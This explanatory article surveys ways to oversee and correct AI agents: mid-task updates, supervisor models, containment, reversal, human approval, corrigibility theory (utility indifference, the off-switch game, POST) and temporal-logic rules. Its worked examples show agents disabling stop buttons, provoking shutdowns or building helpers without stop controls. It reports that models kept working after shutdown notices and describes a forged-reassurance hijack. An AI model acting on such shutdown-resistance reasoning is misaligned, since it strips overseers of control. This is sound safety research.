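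Delivering a message to a running agent is easier than getting the model to act on it. *When Users Change Their Mind* (Zou, Miao and colleagues, 2026) tested six models on 165 web tasks on maps, shopping, forum and similar sites. Each task began with a request that was incomplete, mistaken or too detailed, and the addition, correction or retraction came about 60% of the way through. When the update added a requirement, Claude Opus 4.5 met the final request within 30 further actions in about 55% of tasks. The rate was 44% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 38% for Claude Haiku 4.5, 30% for DeepSeek-V3.1, 26% for a Qwen3 model and 23% for Mistral Large 3. Most successes came within ten actions of the update.

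In one task, the agent was comparing walking and driving times to a university when the user added a starting point. In a failed run, the agent acknowledged the message but left the old starting point in the form, so it reported times for the wrong journey. This can happen even when the harness delivers the correction perfectly, because the outdated information is also in the web page the agent is working on.

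In a separate test with several updates, Opus's success rate rose from 5.45% with no updates to 41.82% with three. Each update carried information the task required, so the rise doesn't show that interruptions themselves help. The comparison runs never received that information, so the scores can't show how much of the difficulty comes from receiving it late. *Benchmarking Coding Agents under Evolving Requirements* (2026) could measure this, because it gives agents the same final requirements either all at the start or in stages.

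Huang and colleagues isolate the effect of a change by saving a coding agent's state partway through a task and restoring it twice. One copy continues undisturbed, and something relevant changes in the other. They ran 120 scenarios at nine points in the task on 17 systems, all of which did worse after the change. The four best were:

| System | Success without a change | Success after a change | Share of successes kept |
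|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 67.35% | 24.79% | 30.20% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 62.01% | 18.33% | 26.02% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 53.76% | 16.09% | 26.54% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 46.22% | 12.56% | 23.94% |

These figures measure more than obedience to new orders. Only three of the benchmark's 12 kinds of change concern what the agent is asked to do, and the others affect things like code, tools or running programs. The changed copy also has extra conditions, such as preserving a colleague's work, so part of the drop may reflect a harder task. But newly disclosed constraints, which resemble what a manager might send, were among the hardest changes. On a score that mostly requires success in both copies, 13 systems got zero for these constraints and the best, Claude Fable 5.1, got 16.2%.

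Ordinary tests can miss these failures. In one run, GPT-5.6 Sol used a function that a colleague had added during the task, then deleted the function while fixing the original bug. All 39 original tests passed.

Updates can also fail because a model doesn't accept them. Wu and colleagues changed the details of maths and programming problems while models were reasoning about them. Accuracy fell by up to 60% when the update came late. The models often questioned whether the update was right and carried on with the old details, even though they had been told in the system message to expect updates. Adding a short note in the model's own voice, stating that the update was verified and came from the user, solved the problem on two easier maths sets and reduced it on harder ones. Most of these tests used open-weight models with no tools, since providers' interfaces don't allow edits in the middle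 of a model's reasoning.

The note creates a security problem. A model that distrusts sudden changes of plan is harder to hijack, but an attacker could write the same reassurance to overcome that distrust. The harness would have to add the note only after checking who sent the message, and remove imitations from everything else the model reads.

### A second model as supervisor

A second model can both notice when an agent needs redirecting and redirect it. In *Learning to Steer LLM Agents and Multi-Agent Systems*, Shen, Gong and colleagues (2026) trained one to correct goal drift, in which a temporary subgoal takes over from the overall task. In their example, a search agent identifies the actress it needs in its first search, then runs three more searches on the same film.

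After each step, the supervisor makes a cheap yes-or-no prediction about whether to intervene. Its score is

z = log p(yes) − log p(no),

where p(yes) and p(no) are the probabilities it gives to the two words. The higher the score relative to an adjustable threshold, the more likely the supervisor is to go on to the expensive stage, in which it reasons at length and writes an intervention.

For training, the researchers take a moment from an earlier run, try several interventions there and let the agent finish the run several times after each. Suppose the agent scores 0.4 on average when left alone, and 0.7, 0.5 and 0.4 after three different interventions. The moment's priority is the average distance of those three scores from 0.4, which is (0.3 + 0.1 + 0)/3 ≈ 0.13, and the supervisor learns to give higher z to moments with higher priority. Training also compares each intervention's score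 with the average of all four scores, 0.5, so it makes the first intervention more likely and the third less likely, and has no direct effect on the second.

The first stage learns where an intervention would change the outcome, for better or worse, so it ranks a moment when intervening would ruin a good run as high as one when it would rescue a bad run. The second stage has to make the intervention a good one.

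The supervisor, an 8-billion-parameter Qwen3 model, watched a 7-billion-parameter search agent, whose parameters stayed fixed, on seven question-answering benchmarks. The agent's average F1, which measures word overlap with the reference answers on a scale from 0 to 100, rose from 42.70 to 49.36, a gain of 6.66 points from about one intervention per task. Without the training, the same supervisor added only 1.84 points. Training the same model to plan in advance gained about 3.2 points, and training it to check the work afterwards gained about 2.2. With the threshold set for the most frequent interventions, the supervisor's gain reached 17.11 points.

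The trained supervisor also improved the performance of three agents not used in its training, by 15.78 points for Llama-3.1-8B, 12.01 for Mistral-7B and 5.92 for the 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. In a system of five cooperating agents, it raised the score by 5.34 points when it could step in at every handoff, while the untrained version lowered the score by 7.14 and more than doubled the number of turns.

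The supervisor is a stronger model than the main agent, so some of the gain may come from better search ideas and not from correcting drift, especially when it intervenes constantly. All the tasks are lookups, so a bad intervention wastes a search but moves no money. The supervisor steers towards whatever goal the harness gives it. When the shop's manager changes the refund policy, the harness has to update that goal, or the supervisor may push the agent back towards the old one.

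### Slowing, isolating and stopping

If a correction fails, or nobody yet knows what to correct, the manager can restrict the agent in stages. Casper and Mindermann describe a "containment ladder" from AGENTSAFE, an IBM framework. The ladder first limits the rate of tool calls, then isolates sensitive resources and, in critical cases, ends with a kill switch from which the agent can't recover.

In the shop, an automatic alarm might slow the agent to one action every five seconds. If the alarm sounds after 15 seconds and the manager still takes 90 seconds to notice and 10 to halt the agent, the agent completes 2 × 15 = 30 actions at full speed and 0.2 × 85 = 17 at the slower speed, leaving 47 to review instead of 200. A false alarm makes customers wait a little, so the shop can trigger a slowdown on weaker evidence than it would need for a shutdown.

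Isolation would block refunds but let the agent keep answering questions about deliveries. For this, the harness needs separate credentials for each tool and speed limits it can change while the agent runs. If one credential covers both the order database and the payment system, the manager has to shut down everything or nothing. She may hesitate to shut everything down on a busy sale morning, and the agent takes two more actions every second she waits.

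### Reversing what the agent did

Stopping the agent leaves its effects in place. The 200 actions from the first calculation might break down as follows.

| Actions | Number | What the shop can do afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Looking up orders | 140 | Nothing to reverse |
| Changing the shop's own order records | 30 | Roll back to the earlier values |
| Sending refunds | 18 | Compensate with a new charge or a request to repay |
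| Emailing customers | 12 | Send a correction, though the original is final |

The harness can roll back the 30 records only if it saved each value before the agent changed it. Restoring a full backup from that morning instead would also erase what staff and customers did in the meantime. Some changes also have to be reversed together, such as marking an order as returned and adding the kettle back to stock. Casper and Mindermann report that Google Cloud has called for "agent undo stacks", which group actions so that they can be reversed as a unit.

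Compensation means taking a new action that offsets an old one. To offset a refund, for example, the harness needs the refund's transaction number and a way to issue the opposite payment. It may still not recover the money, because a customer who has already spent the refund can refuse to repay it.

The shop can make more of its actions reversible by delaying them. If the harness holds every refund for two minutes before sending it, all 18 are still in the queue when the agent halts after 100 seconds, and staff can cancel the bad ones. The same delay would let them cancel the 12 emails. Customers would wait two minutes longer, which few would notice.

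Agents can't yet reliably clean up after themselves. On the changes in SWE-Shift that involve external effects, GPT-6 Astra had the highest paired score at 22.1%, and 13 of the 17 systems scored zero. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol received a cancellation after an external effect had already happened and compensated for the effect correctly, but its files still failed the final checks. So it's safer to write the reversal steps into the harness in advance than to ask the agent to work them out after a failure.

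### Asking a person first

The best time to intervene in an irreversible action is before it happens. LangChain, a toolkit for building agents, lets a person approve, edit or reject each proposed tool call, according to Casper and Mindermann. OpenAI's Operator, an agent that uses a web browser, has a "watch mode" that requires active supervision on sensitive sites such as email. The harness has to hold the proposed call, show the person what it would do and record the decision. If the person edits the call, the harness must also pass the change to the model. Otherwise, when a manager cuts a refund from £40 to £20, the agent may still promise the customer £40.

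If the shop required approval for every refund and email, the manager would get the 30 requests in the example within 100 seconds, about one every three seconds. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* calls it approval fatigue when people get so many requests that they stop paying close attention to what they approve.

Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users of its coding agent approve 97% of requests to run individual actions but reject 39% of the plans it presents. In a study for the company, a research vendor recruited 1,053 paid testers and slipped one clearly dangerous command into each session. The testers caught it 13.6% of the time, while an automatic classifier blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers' rate fell from about 17% early in a session to about 5% after 50 or more requests.

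The testers knew they were being evaluated, though not on what, and had no project of their own to lose, so they may have been less careful than developers usually are. Anthropic also sells the product and was justifying its decision to replace approval requests with the classifier by default. Even so, the decline over a session is hard to dismiss, and the contrast between plans and individual actions suggests asking people to approve plans. The manager is more likely to think about "refund all orders delayed by over a week" than about the 43rd refund under that plan. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to live systems themselves.

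An earlier Anthropic study measured how people supervise Claude Code in ordinary use. According to The Decoder, new users let the agent run without approving individual actions in about 20% of sessions, and users with around 750 sessions did so in over 40%. Blockchain News reports that the experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. As users gain experience, they seem to move from checking each step in advance to watching the agent and stepping in.

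Part of the increase in automatic approval may come from people changing a setting. The Greek Courier's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a repost of Anthropic's text, notes that Claude Code required manual approval by default at the time. The interruption rates also don't show whether users stepped in at the right moments or how many mistakes they missed. This matters more as agents run longer. Between October 2025 and January 2026, the longest 0.1% of turns went from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes, while the median stayed at around 45 seconds, according to a summary on jc-aiwiki.

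### The EU's stop requirement

Article 14 of the EU AI Act will require some of these controls for AI systems that the Act classifies as high-risk. As Casper and Mindermann quote the article, people overseeing such a system must be able to interrupt it through a "stop" button and to "disregard, override or reverse the output".

Reversing an agent's action is harder than disregarding a model's output. A bank employee can ignore a score on a screen, but reversing a payment takes a transaction record, a way to compensate and sometimes the recipient's cooperation. A stop button alone also does little if the overseer has approved the last 50 requests without reading them.

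EU lawmakers have postponed these duties to 2 December 2027 for some high-risk systems and 2 August 2028 for others, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). A shop's refund agent probably falls outside the high-risk category, which covers uses such as hiring and credit scoring, so for now it is up to the manager and whoever builds the harness to agree on a stop button.

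## Designing agents with no reason to resist correction

The harness can stop the shop's agent as long as the agent doesn't interfere with the stop control. Engineers can put the control out of its reach, but a more capable agent with broader tools might find a way around the barrier if that helped with its task. Some researchers therefore try to design agents for which interfering would never help. They call an agent corrigible if it doesn't resist correction or shutdown, or try to cause or prevent either.

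### Why being stopped lowers the score

Most of this work describes an agent by a utility function, which gives every outcome a number. The agent picks the action with the highest expected utility, which is the average of those numbers weighted by each outcome's probability.

Suppose the shop's agent maximises the number of complaints it resolves in a day. It resolves 100 if nobody stops it and 20 if the manager presses the stop button that morning, which has a 50% chance of happening. Its expected total is 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 20 = 60. If it can disable the button in the time it takes to resolve five complaints, the total rises to 95. It therefore disables the button, even though nobody programmed it to preserve itself. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) quotes co-author Stuart Russell's remark that "you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead" to make the same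 point.

The argument doesn't depend much on the goal. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) describes a model by Turner and colleagues in which an agent can enter one of two rooms, which lead to further states, or an off state that it can never leave. If the rewards of the states are random, the off state is seldom the best. With nine alternatives and rewards drawn independently from the same distribution, it is the best one time in ten.

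Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, replies that an agent's goals aren't drawn at random. Training carries over to new situations, so a model that wouldn't steal a garden snake is also unlikely to steal an albino one. An agent may also have several goals, and respect for people's wishes could outweigh the advantage of staying on. Thorstad disputes the claim that it's hard to build a competent agent that would stop when asked in order to avert a catastrophe, but he doesn't claim that agents will never resist. In toy experiments, some current models have kept working after a shutdown notice, though clearer instructions removed most of this behaviour.

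### Five requirements

Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues (2015), in *Corrigibility*, turned the problem into a question about utility functions. Let U_N be the function for normal work and U_S one that rewards shutting down. The programmers want to combine them into a function U that meets five requirements:

1. The agent shuts down if someone presses the button.
2. It has no incentive to prevent the press.
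3. It has no incentive to press the button itself or cause someone else to.
4. It builds other agents only if they obey shutdown commands too.
5. Otherwise, it maximises U_N.

An obvious approach gives the agent U_N if nobody presses the button and a fixed score for shutting down if someone does. In the example above, that score was 20, so the agent did better by disabling the button. If the score is 300, leaving the button alone gives an expected score of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 300 = 200. Provoking the manager until she is 90% likely to press it, which means resolving five fewer complaints if she doesn't, gives 0.1 × 95 + 0.9 × 300 = 279.5. A score of 100 removes both incentives, but only while the agent expects to resolve 100 complaints. On a busy afternoon with 200 to resolve, the agent would again have a reason to disable the button.

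Programmers could instead add penalties for deceiving people or blocking the button. Soares and colleagues reject this because the agent would still gain from any influence that the definition of deception misses, so it would search for ways to exert such influence. They compare adding these penalties to fixing a toaster that burns bread by adding a refrigerating element.

### Utility indifference

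In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined a person with a finger on a detonator, ready to destroy an AI at the first sign of defection. The AI could seize the detonator, but it would gain nothing by doing so if it were indifferent to the explosion.

Soares and colleagues analysed a version of his idea. After a first action a,

U = U_N if nobody presses the button, and U = U_S + f(a) if someone does, where

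f(a) = E[U_N | no press, a] − E[U_S | press, a].

E[U_N | no press, a] is the average of U_N, after action a, over the cases where nobody presses the button. The term f(a) subtracts the utility the agent expects from shutting down and adds the utility it would expect from carrying on. The agent's expected utility is then the same whether or not someone presses the button.

For the shop's agent, leaving the button alone is now worth 100 and disabling it is worth 95. Soares and colleagues prove that such an agent never gives up any U_N to change the chance that the button is pressed. Once the manager has pressed the button, no later action changes f(a), so the agent maximizes U_S by shutting down.

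Until someone presses the button, the agent behaves exactly as if it were certain that nobody will. This causes two failures, the first of which involves other agents. Suppose the agent writes software for some helpers, and leaving out their stop control saves effort worth 0.01 under U_N. If the manager then presses the button, the helpers keep running and reduce U_S by 1,000. But f(a) rises by 1,000.01, which offsets that loss and leaves a net gain of 0.01, so the agent omits the control. It would do so however large the harm was.

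The other failure is that the agent has an incentive to "manage the news". Suppose U_N is 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails. If the agent only watches the coin, its expected utility is 5. But it could also build an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails. The button would then stay unpressed only after heads, so E[U_N | no press, a] is 10, and the agent builds the arm. In the shop, the agent would arrange a shutdown for every bad day.

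Programmers also have to decide when to calculate the compensation. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, considers a naive version that sets the compensation to the value the agent expects when it reaches the point where someone might stop it. If a route past the manager's desk is worth 40 from the desk onward and a detour is worth 60, the agent takes the detour.

Soares and colleagues suggested that counterfactual reasoning might fix the problem with the coin. The agent would consider what would happen if something outside its control kept the button unpressed. The coin would then still land tails half the time, so the agent would gain nothing from the arm. According to *Human Control* (Carey and Everitt, 2023), a later method, causal indifference, also gives the agent a reason to prepare for shutdown and to avoid building agents that disobey.

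### Deferring because the goal is uncertain

In the off-switch game of Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, an agent maximises value for a person without knowing exactly what she values. The agent can act without consulting her, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for her to allow it or switch the agent off.

Say the shop's agent is considering a refund for everyone whose order came late. The refund is worth +10 to the manager with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Acting is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2, and switching off is worth 0. If the manager always judges correctly, she allows the good refund and blocks the bad one, so deferring to her is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

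In general, let U_a be the action's value and π(U_a) the probability that she allows it. The incentive to defer is

Δ = E[π(U_a) U_a] − max{E[U_a], 0},

which is 6 − 2 = 4 here. With a perfect judge, Δ is never negative, for the same reason that free information never makes a decision worse on average. It is strictly positive whenever the agent thinks the action could be either good or bad.

Now suppose that the manager errs with probability e in both cases. Deferring is worth

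0.6(1 − e) × 10 − 0.4e × 10 = 6 − 10e,

which beats acting only while e is below 0.4. For an agent that thinks the refund is good with probability p, where p is at least one half, acting is worth 20p − 10 and deferring 10p − 10e. Deferring is therefore better only while e < 1 − p, so the manager must be wrong less often than the agent expects to be. At p = 0.99 she can err at most 1% of the time. At p = 1 the agent gains nothing by deferring even to a perfect judge, and loses if she makes any mistakes at all. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues don't regard this as always bad. A self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool shouldn't offer the toddler an off switch.

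Wrongly blocking good actions can make deferring worse than acting, but wrongly allowing bad ones can't, because the agent would have taken those anyway. The testers in Anthropic's study caught 13.6% of dangerous commands. If the manager caught bad refunds at that rate and allowed every good one, deferring would be worth 6 − 0.4 × 0.864 × 10 ≈ 2.5. The agent would still defer, although she would stop few of the bad refunds.

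Carey's main objection is that the result depends on the agent having the right beliefs about what people value. Suppose a programming mistake makes the agent certain that the refund is worth 10 when it is actually worth −10, and the agent believes the manager errs 1% of the time. It then values acting at 10 and deferring at 9.9, so it bypasses her. If she reaches for the switch, the agent treats this as one of her errors.

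Soares and colleagues had made a similar point with an agent whose goal is to maximise everyone's inner satisfaction. It may be unsure whether opiates or stimulants do this better, and it will learn from people's reactions. But it will resist when they try to stop it from drugging them, because it was never uncertain about the goal itself. *Corrigibility with Utility Preservation* (2019) notes that an agent that lets people amend its goal also has an incentive to manipulate them into making the goal easier to satisfy.

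*The Oversight Game* (2025) extends the model to many steps, at each of which the agent either acts or asks. The agent's incentive to ask comes from rewards it has learned rather than from built-in uncertainty. This is closer to how developers train agents, but it makes the incentive depend on the quality of the training.

### Learning from interruptions

Stopping an agent during training can teach it to avoid being stopped. Suppose an agent is learning whether to take on payment disputes or routine questions. It earns 10 for each dispute it finishes, but its manager interrupts half of the disputes, and those earn 0. It earns 6 for each routine question, and the manager never interrupts those. If the agent averages its rewards for each type of task, it values disputes at 5 and learns to choose routine questions.

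In 2016, Orseau and Armstrong called an agent safely interruptible if interruptions don't change the behaviour it eventually learns. Whether an agent has this property depends on how it updates its estimates. Let Q(s, a) be its estimate of the value of action a in state s. After receiving reward r and reaching state s′, the SARSA algorithm moves this estimate towards

r + γ Q(s′, a′),

where a′ is the action the agent takes next, even if the manager forced it. The discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, reduces the weight of later rewards. Q-learning instead moves the estimate towards

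r + γ max_b Q(s′, b),

which uses the best available next action b, whatever happened. With γ = 1, it still values disputes at 10. Cullen, Garland and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Shutdownable Agents*, name Q-learning and a modified SARSA as algorithms with the property. The modification replaces the forced action with one that the agent would have chosen itself.

The proof applies to learning in the limit, in small environments, with interruptions that leave the agent enough chances to try every action. It doesn't cover the usual methods for training language models, which adjust the model based on the results of its own attempts. Safe interruptibility also limits only what the agent learns from interruptions, so an agent that knows from another source that a shutdown would lower its score can still plan to avoid one.

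### No preference about when to stop

Thornley (2025), in *Shutdownable Agents through POST-Agency*, starts from results that explain why indifference is so hard to maintain. One is his own theorem of 2024, which assumes an agent that

- ranks two options the same way whatever else is on offer,
- ranks options consistently, so that if X beats Y and Y beats Z, X beats Z,
- favours a higher chance of a better outcome,
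- doesn't care about swaps between outcomes it ranks equally,
- plans by predicting its own later choices, and
- attaches no importance in itself to having tampered with the button.

Such an agent will reliably prevent the button from being pressed if it prefers the outcome it expects without a press, and will reliably cause a press if it prefers the outcome it expects with one.

Avoiding both requires the agent to have no preference, but this lack of preference is fragile if the agent's preferences are complete, as they are when every outcome has a single score. If a short run and a long run both score 50, adding one point to the long run makes the agent seek it.

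Thornley proposes training agents with incomplete preferences. He defines preference by behaviour, so an agent prefers X to Y if it always chooses X over Y, and lacks a preference if it chooses between them at random. In his example, someone chooses at random between pistachio and either mint or mint choc chip, but always takes mint choc chip over mint. No single score per flavour can produce this pattern. The person could be talked into swapping mint choc chip for pistachio and then pistachio for mint, which would leave him worse off, but he can avoid this by sticking to a plan.

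The condition Thornley wants is called POST, for Preferences Only Between Same-Length Trajectories. A trajectory is a possible run of the agent from start to shutdown. The agent has preferences between many runs of the same length and none between runs of different lengths. With some further conditions, he proves that it then follows a rule called Neutrality+. If options X and Y leave the same set L of lengths possible, the agent chooses X whenever

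Σ_{l∈L} u(X | l) > Σ_{l∈L} u(Y | l),

where u(X | l) is the expected utility of X given a run of length l. The probabilities of the different lengths have dropped out.

In the complaints example, leaving the button alone gives 20 complaints on a short run and 100 on a long one. Disabling it lowers both totals by five, to 15 and 95. Suppose disabling it also cuts the chance of a short run from 50% to 10%. Expected utility then rises from 60 to 0.1 × 15 + 0.9 × 95 = 87, so an ordinary maximiser disables the button. Under Neutrality+, the agent compares 20 + 100 = 120 with 15 + 95 = 110 and leaves the button alone.

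This works whatever the agent's goal is, even if that goal is making paperclips. But the rule only prevents the agent from giving something up to delay shutdown. If an action helped with the work on runs of every length and also disabled the button, the agent would take it.

Thorstad objects that the theorem describes an agent nobody has asked to stop. He gives the example of his dog, which would rather eat what it finds on a walk but drops it when told to. He argues that a request to shut down is evidence that carrying on is dangerous, and that an agent that respects people's wishes has a further reason to comply. Thornley presents POST as a third line of defence, in case developers fail both to align an agent fully and to make it averse to resisting shutdown. The two disagree about how likely that combination of failures is, which can't be settled by the theorem.

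#### Training for random choice

To train for POST, developers place the agent in the same situation repeatedly, hide its earlier choices from it, and reduce the reward for run lengths it has already chosen often. In Cullen and colleagues' grid puzzles, an agent collects coins and can press a button that delays shutdown. In round i, a coin of value c earns

λ^(a − (i − 1)/k) × c/m,

where λ is a constant below 1, a counts how often the agent has already chosen this run length, k is the number of available lengths, and m is the most it could collect in a run of that length. With λ = 0.9 and two lengths, suppose the agent chose the long run in both of the first two rounds. In round three, a perfect long run earns 0.9¹ = 0.9 and a perfect short run earns 0.9⁻¹ ≈ 1.11. The agent can't remember its earlier choices, so it can't alternate, and its best strategy is to choose at random and then collect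 as much as it can.

Thornley, Roman and colleagues (2024) first tested this in *Towards shutdownable agents via stochastic choice*, using simple agents each trained on a single puzzle. Cullen and colleagues trained neural networks on 976 puzzles and tested them on 200 new ones. They measured usefulness as the share of available coins an agent collected given the run length. They also measured neutrality, which for two run lengths is 1 if the agent chooses each half the time and 0 if it always chooses the same one. Two training algorithms gave usefulness scores of 0.74 and 0.75, which were 11% and 18% higher than with ordinary rewards. Their neutrality scores were 0.75 and 0.77. In a single puzzle, neutrality of 0.75 corresponds to choosing one length about 79% of the time. A language model choosing between five written options scored 1.0 for usefulness and 0.96 for neutrality.

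These tests measure random choice between lengths, but shutdown calls for a test of whether the agent pays to influence it. A later summary on LessWrong, *Towards shutdownable agents generalizing stochastic choice*, reports such a test on two language models. The average probability of paying fell from 0.62 before training to 0.30 after it for Qwen, and from 0.42 to 0.23 for Llama. An agent that followed Neutrality+ would score 0, so training brought both models closer to that standard but left them well short of it.

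Thorstad's other objection is that a neutral agent can collect less than one that resists shutdown. Suppose a puzzle's short run has a coin worth 2 and its long run has one worth 4. An agent that always delays shutdown collects 4, while a neutral one averages 3, although both get perfect usefulness scores. If the long run's coin were worth 100, the first agent would collect 100 and the neutral one would average 51. Cullen and colleagues accept that their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense. Thornley expects the loss to matter less outside such puzzles, where chance also affects how long a run lasts and Neutrality+ applies, but nobody has tested this with an agent doing real work.

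### Ranking safety above the task

In *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, Nayebi (2025) gives an agent five objectives and adds them up using weights that keep the task from outweighing safety. The weights below are one set that satisfies his conditions if task values run from −1 to 1 and a constant in his impact penalty is −0.5.

| Objective | Score | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Deference | +1 for waiting for approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off | 10 |
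| Access to the off switch | 0 if the expected chance that the switch works stays the same, lower if it changes | 7 |
| Truthfulness | +1 if every message is true, −1 otherwise | 6 |
| Low impact | 0 if other goals stay as reachable as before, down to −1 if they don't | 5 |
| Task | Value of the work, from −1 to 1 | 1 |

The agent loses 2 × 10 = 20 points on deference if it acts without approval, and can gain at most 2 × 6 + 5 + 2 = 19 points on truthfulness, impact and the task combined. So it always waits for approval, and Nayebi proves that every optimal agent does so in a game with one decision. The switch objective doesn't affect this choice because its score is always 0. Nayebi's definition counts any state that follows an off command as shut down, so every switch counts as working.

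Nayebi's agent waits because waiting carries the largest reward, not because it is uncertain. In the original game, the agent's uncertainty gives it a reason to wait, but Nayebi reports a finding by Garber and colleagues that giving the person more information can sometimes weaken that incentive. His agent avoids this problem because it waits regardless of what anyone knows, but it also asks for approval of every action, even trivial ones.

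He also shows that a corrigible agent can still do harm on average. To prove a net benefit, he assumes an overseer who switches the agent off whenever shutdown has the higher expected value. People who click through dozens of requests don't meet this assumption.

Nayebi's result for many steps is weaker than it first appears. It requires each of three safety margins, calculated from the weights, to exceed 2Bγ/(1 − γ), where γ is the discount factor and B is the largest total score possible in one step. Under his definitions, the smallest margin can't be more than a fifth of B whatever the weights, so γ has to be below 1/11. A reward one step away then counts for less than a tenth of an immediate one, which rules out any agent that plans ahead. Nayebi proposes widening the gaps between weights as γ approaches 1, but this can't help, because B grows along with the margins.

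Even for such a short-sighted agent, the bound on the probability of failure multiplies the training error by more than 2.5 billion over ten steps. The guarantee of net benefit over many steps holds only if every step has the highest possible value on average and there is no error. The result for a single decision has neither problem.

### Training, new agents and checking

An agent built on a language model is a trained network, it may start other agents, and outsiders need some way to check it. The proposals differ in how they handle each of these facts.

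| Proposal | Does it survive training? | Does it extend to agents the agent creates? | Can someone check a trained network? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility indifference | Only if estimates of the compensation are accurate | No, though causal indifference improves on this | The formula, but not whether the network follows it |
| Off-switch game | Only if the agent stays suitably uncertain | Yes, under the same assumptions | Not without access to its beliefs |
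| Safe interruptibility | Yes, for certain algorithms | Not addressed | The algorithm, which is enough for this property |
| POST | Partly, in small tests | Not required | By repeated trials |
| Nayebi's objectives | Yes for one decision, if the worst error is small | Assumed | The weights, but not the worst error |

Small errors in the compensation can undo utility indifference. If the agent expects 100 from carrying on but the compensation is 80, leaving the button alone is worth 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 80 = 90. Disabling it is worth 95, so the agent again has an incentive to resist.

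Nayebi's bound allows for errors. With the weights above, the probability of failure in one decision is at most 3.2 times a combined error, so guaranteeing a probability below 1% requires an error of about 0.003 on a scale where deference alone has a weight of 10. His abstract describes the error as mean-squared, but the theorem uses the largest error over all possible histories. A developer can estimate an average error from test cases, but the largest may occur in a case that nobody tested, and an agent that searches for high scores is likely to find that case.

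The off-switch game is the most encouraging approach for new agents. If deferring to the manager is worth 6 and acting alone is worth 2, a helper also does better by deferring. Nayebi simply defines every new agent as inheriting the same objectives, and he proves that no general method can decide whether an arbitrary modified agent will stay corrigible. A POST agent has no particular reason to build helpers that are neutral about shutdown. But it wouldn't spend resources hiding helpers just to outlast a shutdown, so staff would have a better chance of noticing them. In today's systems, the harness starts the helpers and can apply the same stop control to each.

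POST is the easiest of these properties to test on a finished network, because it is defined by what the agent does. A tester can put the agent in the same situation many times and count its choices. Estimating one probability to within five percentage points, at 95% confidence, takes about 400 trials. Those trials cover only one situation, and they are informative only if the agent behaves the same when it can tell that someone is testing it.

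## Turning requirements into rules a machine can check

Nobody can yet inspect a trained network and confirm that it will never resist correction. It is much easier to check an agent's actions against a written rule, as the harness does with the refund cap. The cap was simple to write down because checking it means comparing two numbers. But most of a shop's requirements start out as sentences, and someone has to turn each one into a specification before a machine can check it.

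Any proof or test then applies only to that specification. If the specification differs from what the manager meant, the proof is still valid but doesn't show that her actual requirement is met. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 38 studies, calls this false assurance, because a checker can report no violations for an unsafe plan. It concludes that the bottleneck is writing the specification, and that more powerful checking can't make up for a wrong one.

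### One requirement in temporal logic

Take the requirement "no refund before the customer's identity is verified". An engineer first chooses basic statements that are true or false at each step of the trace. Let refund(c) be true at a step where the harness sends a refund to customer c, and verify(c) at a step where an identity check on c succeeds. Linear temporal logic, which belongs to the most common family of formal languages in the survey (13 of the 38 studies), combines these statements with a few operators:

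- ¬p means that p is false at this step.
- □p ("always p") means that p is true at this step and every later one.
- ◇p ("eventually p") means that p is true at this step or some later one.
- p U q ("p until q") means that q becomes true at some step, and p is true at every step before that.
- p W q ("p weak until q") means the same, except that q may never become true, in which case p stays true to the end of the trace.

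The requirement then becomes

for every customer c: ¬refund(c) W verify(c).

In words, customer c gets no refund until c passes an identity check, and c may never pass one. If the rule used U instead of W, it would also require every customer to pass a check eventually, so the agent would violate the rule whenever a customer only asked about opening hours.

The formula's effect also depends on what its basic statements refer to. If the engineer makes verify(c) true whenever the agent requests a check, the rule allows a refund even after a failed check. If refund(c) covers only card payments but the agent can also issue gift cards, the rule does not restrict gift cards. Researchers use the term "grounding" for tying each statement to the right tool calls and results.

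The English sentence also doesn't specify how long a verification lasts. If a trace covers a year, a refund in June satisfies the formula even if the only check was in January. The manager may want a new check in every conversation, but that is a decision about her business and can't be derived from logic.

### Two translations that parse and are wrong

A formula is syntactically correct if a program can parse it, and semantically correct if it allows exactly the behavior its author meant to allow. Both of the following formulas parse.

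The first loses the order of events:

for every customer c: ◇refund(c) → ◇verify(c).

The arrow means "if … then", so if c ever gets a refund, c also passes an identity check at some point, possibly after the refund.

The other loses track of who is who:

¬(some customer gets a refund) W (some customer passes a check).

Once anyone passes a check, the agent may refund everyone. A fraudster could verify his own account and then request a refund on somebody else's order.

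| Trace | Intended rule | Order lost | Customer lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verify Ana, refund Ana | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Answer Ana's question, end | Allowed | Allowed | Allowed |
| Refund Ana, verify Ana | Forbidden | Allowed | Forbidden |
| Verify Ben, refund Ana | Forbidden | Forbidden | Allowed |

All three formulas give the same result on the top two rows, which describe most conversations. A shop that tested its rules on a week of ordinary traffic would probably not notice that it had the wrong formula.

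He, Desai and colleagues (2026), in *SOTERIA*, write rules for an airline agent in a form that makes both mistakes easier to spot. One rule requires the agent to check that a passenger hasn't flown any part of a reservation before cancelling it. In slightly simplified notation, it reads

∀c : Cancel. ∃c′ : NoneFlown. c′ ≺ c ∧ c′.id = c.id ∧ c′.result = true.

That is, for every call c that cancels a reservation, there is a call c′ that checks for flown flights, comes before c, concerns the same reservation, and returns "true". Without c′ ≺ c, the check could come after the cancellation. Without c′.id = c.id, a check on one reservation would be enough to cancel another, and without the last condition, a failed check would be enough. Another of their rules requires a refund amount to come from data returned by an earlier lookup of the same reservation. Basic temporal operators can't express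 this rule because it concerns where the amount came from as well as when the lookup happened.

### Drafting and checking rules automatically

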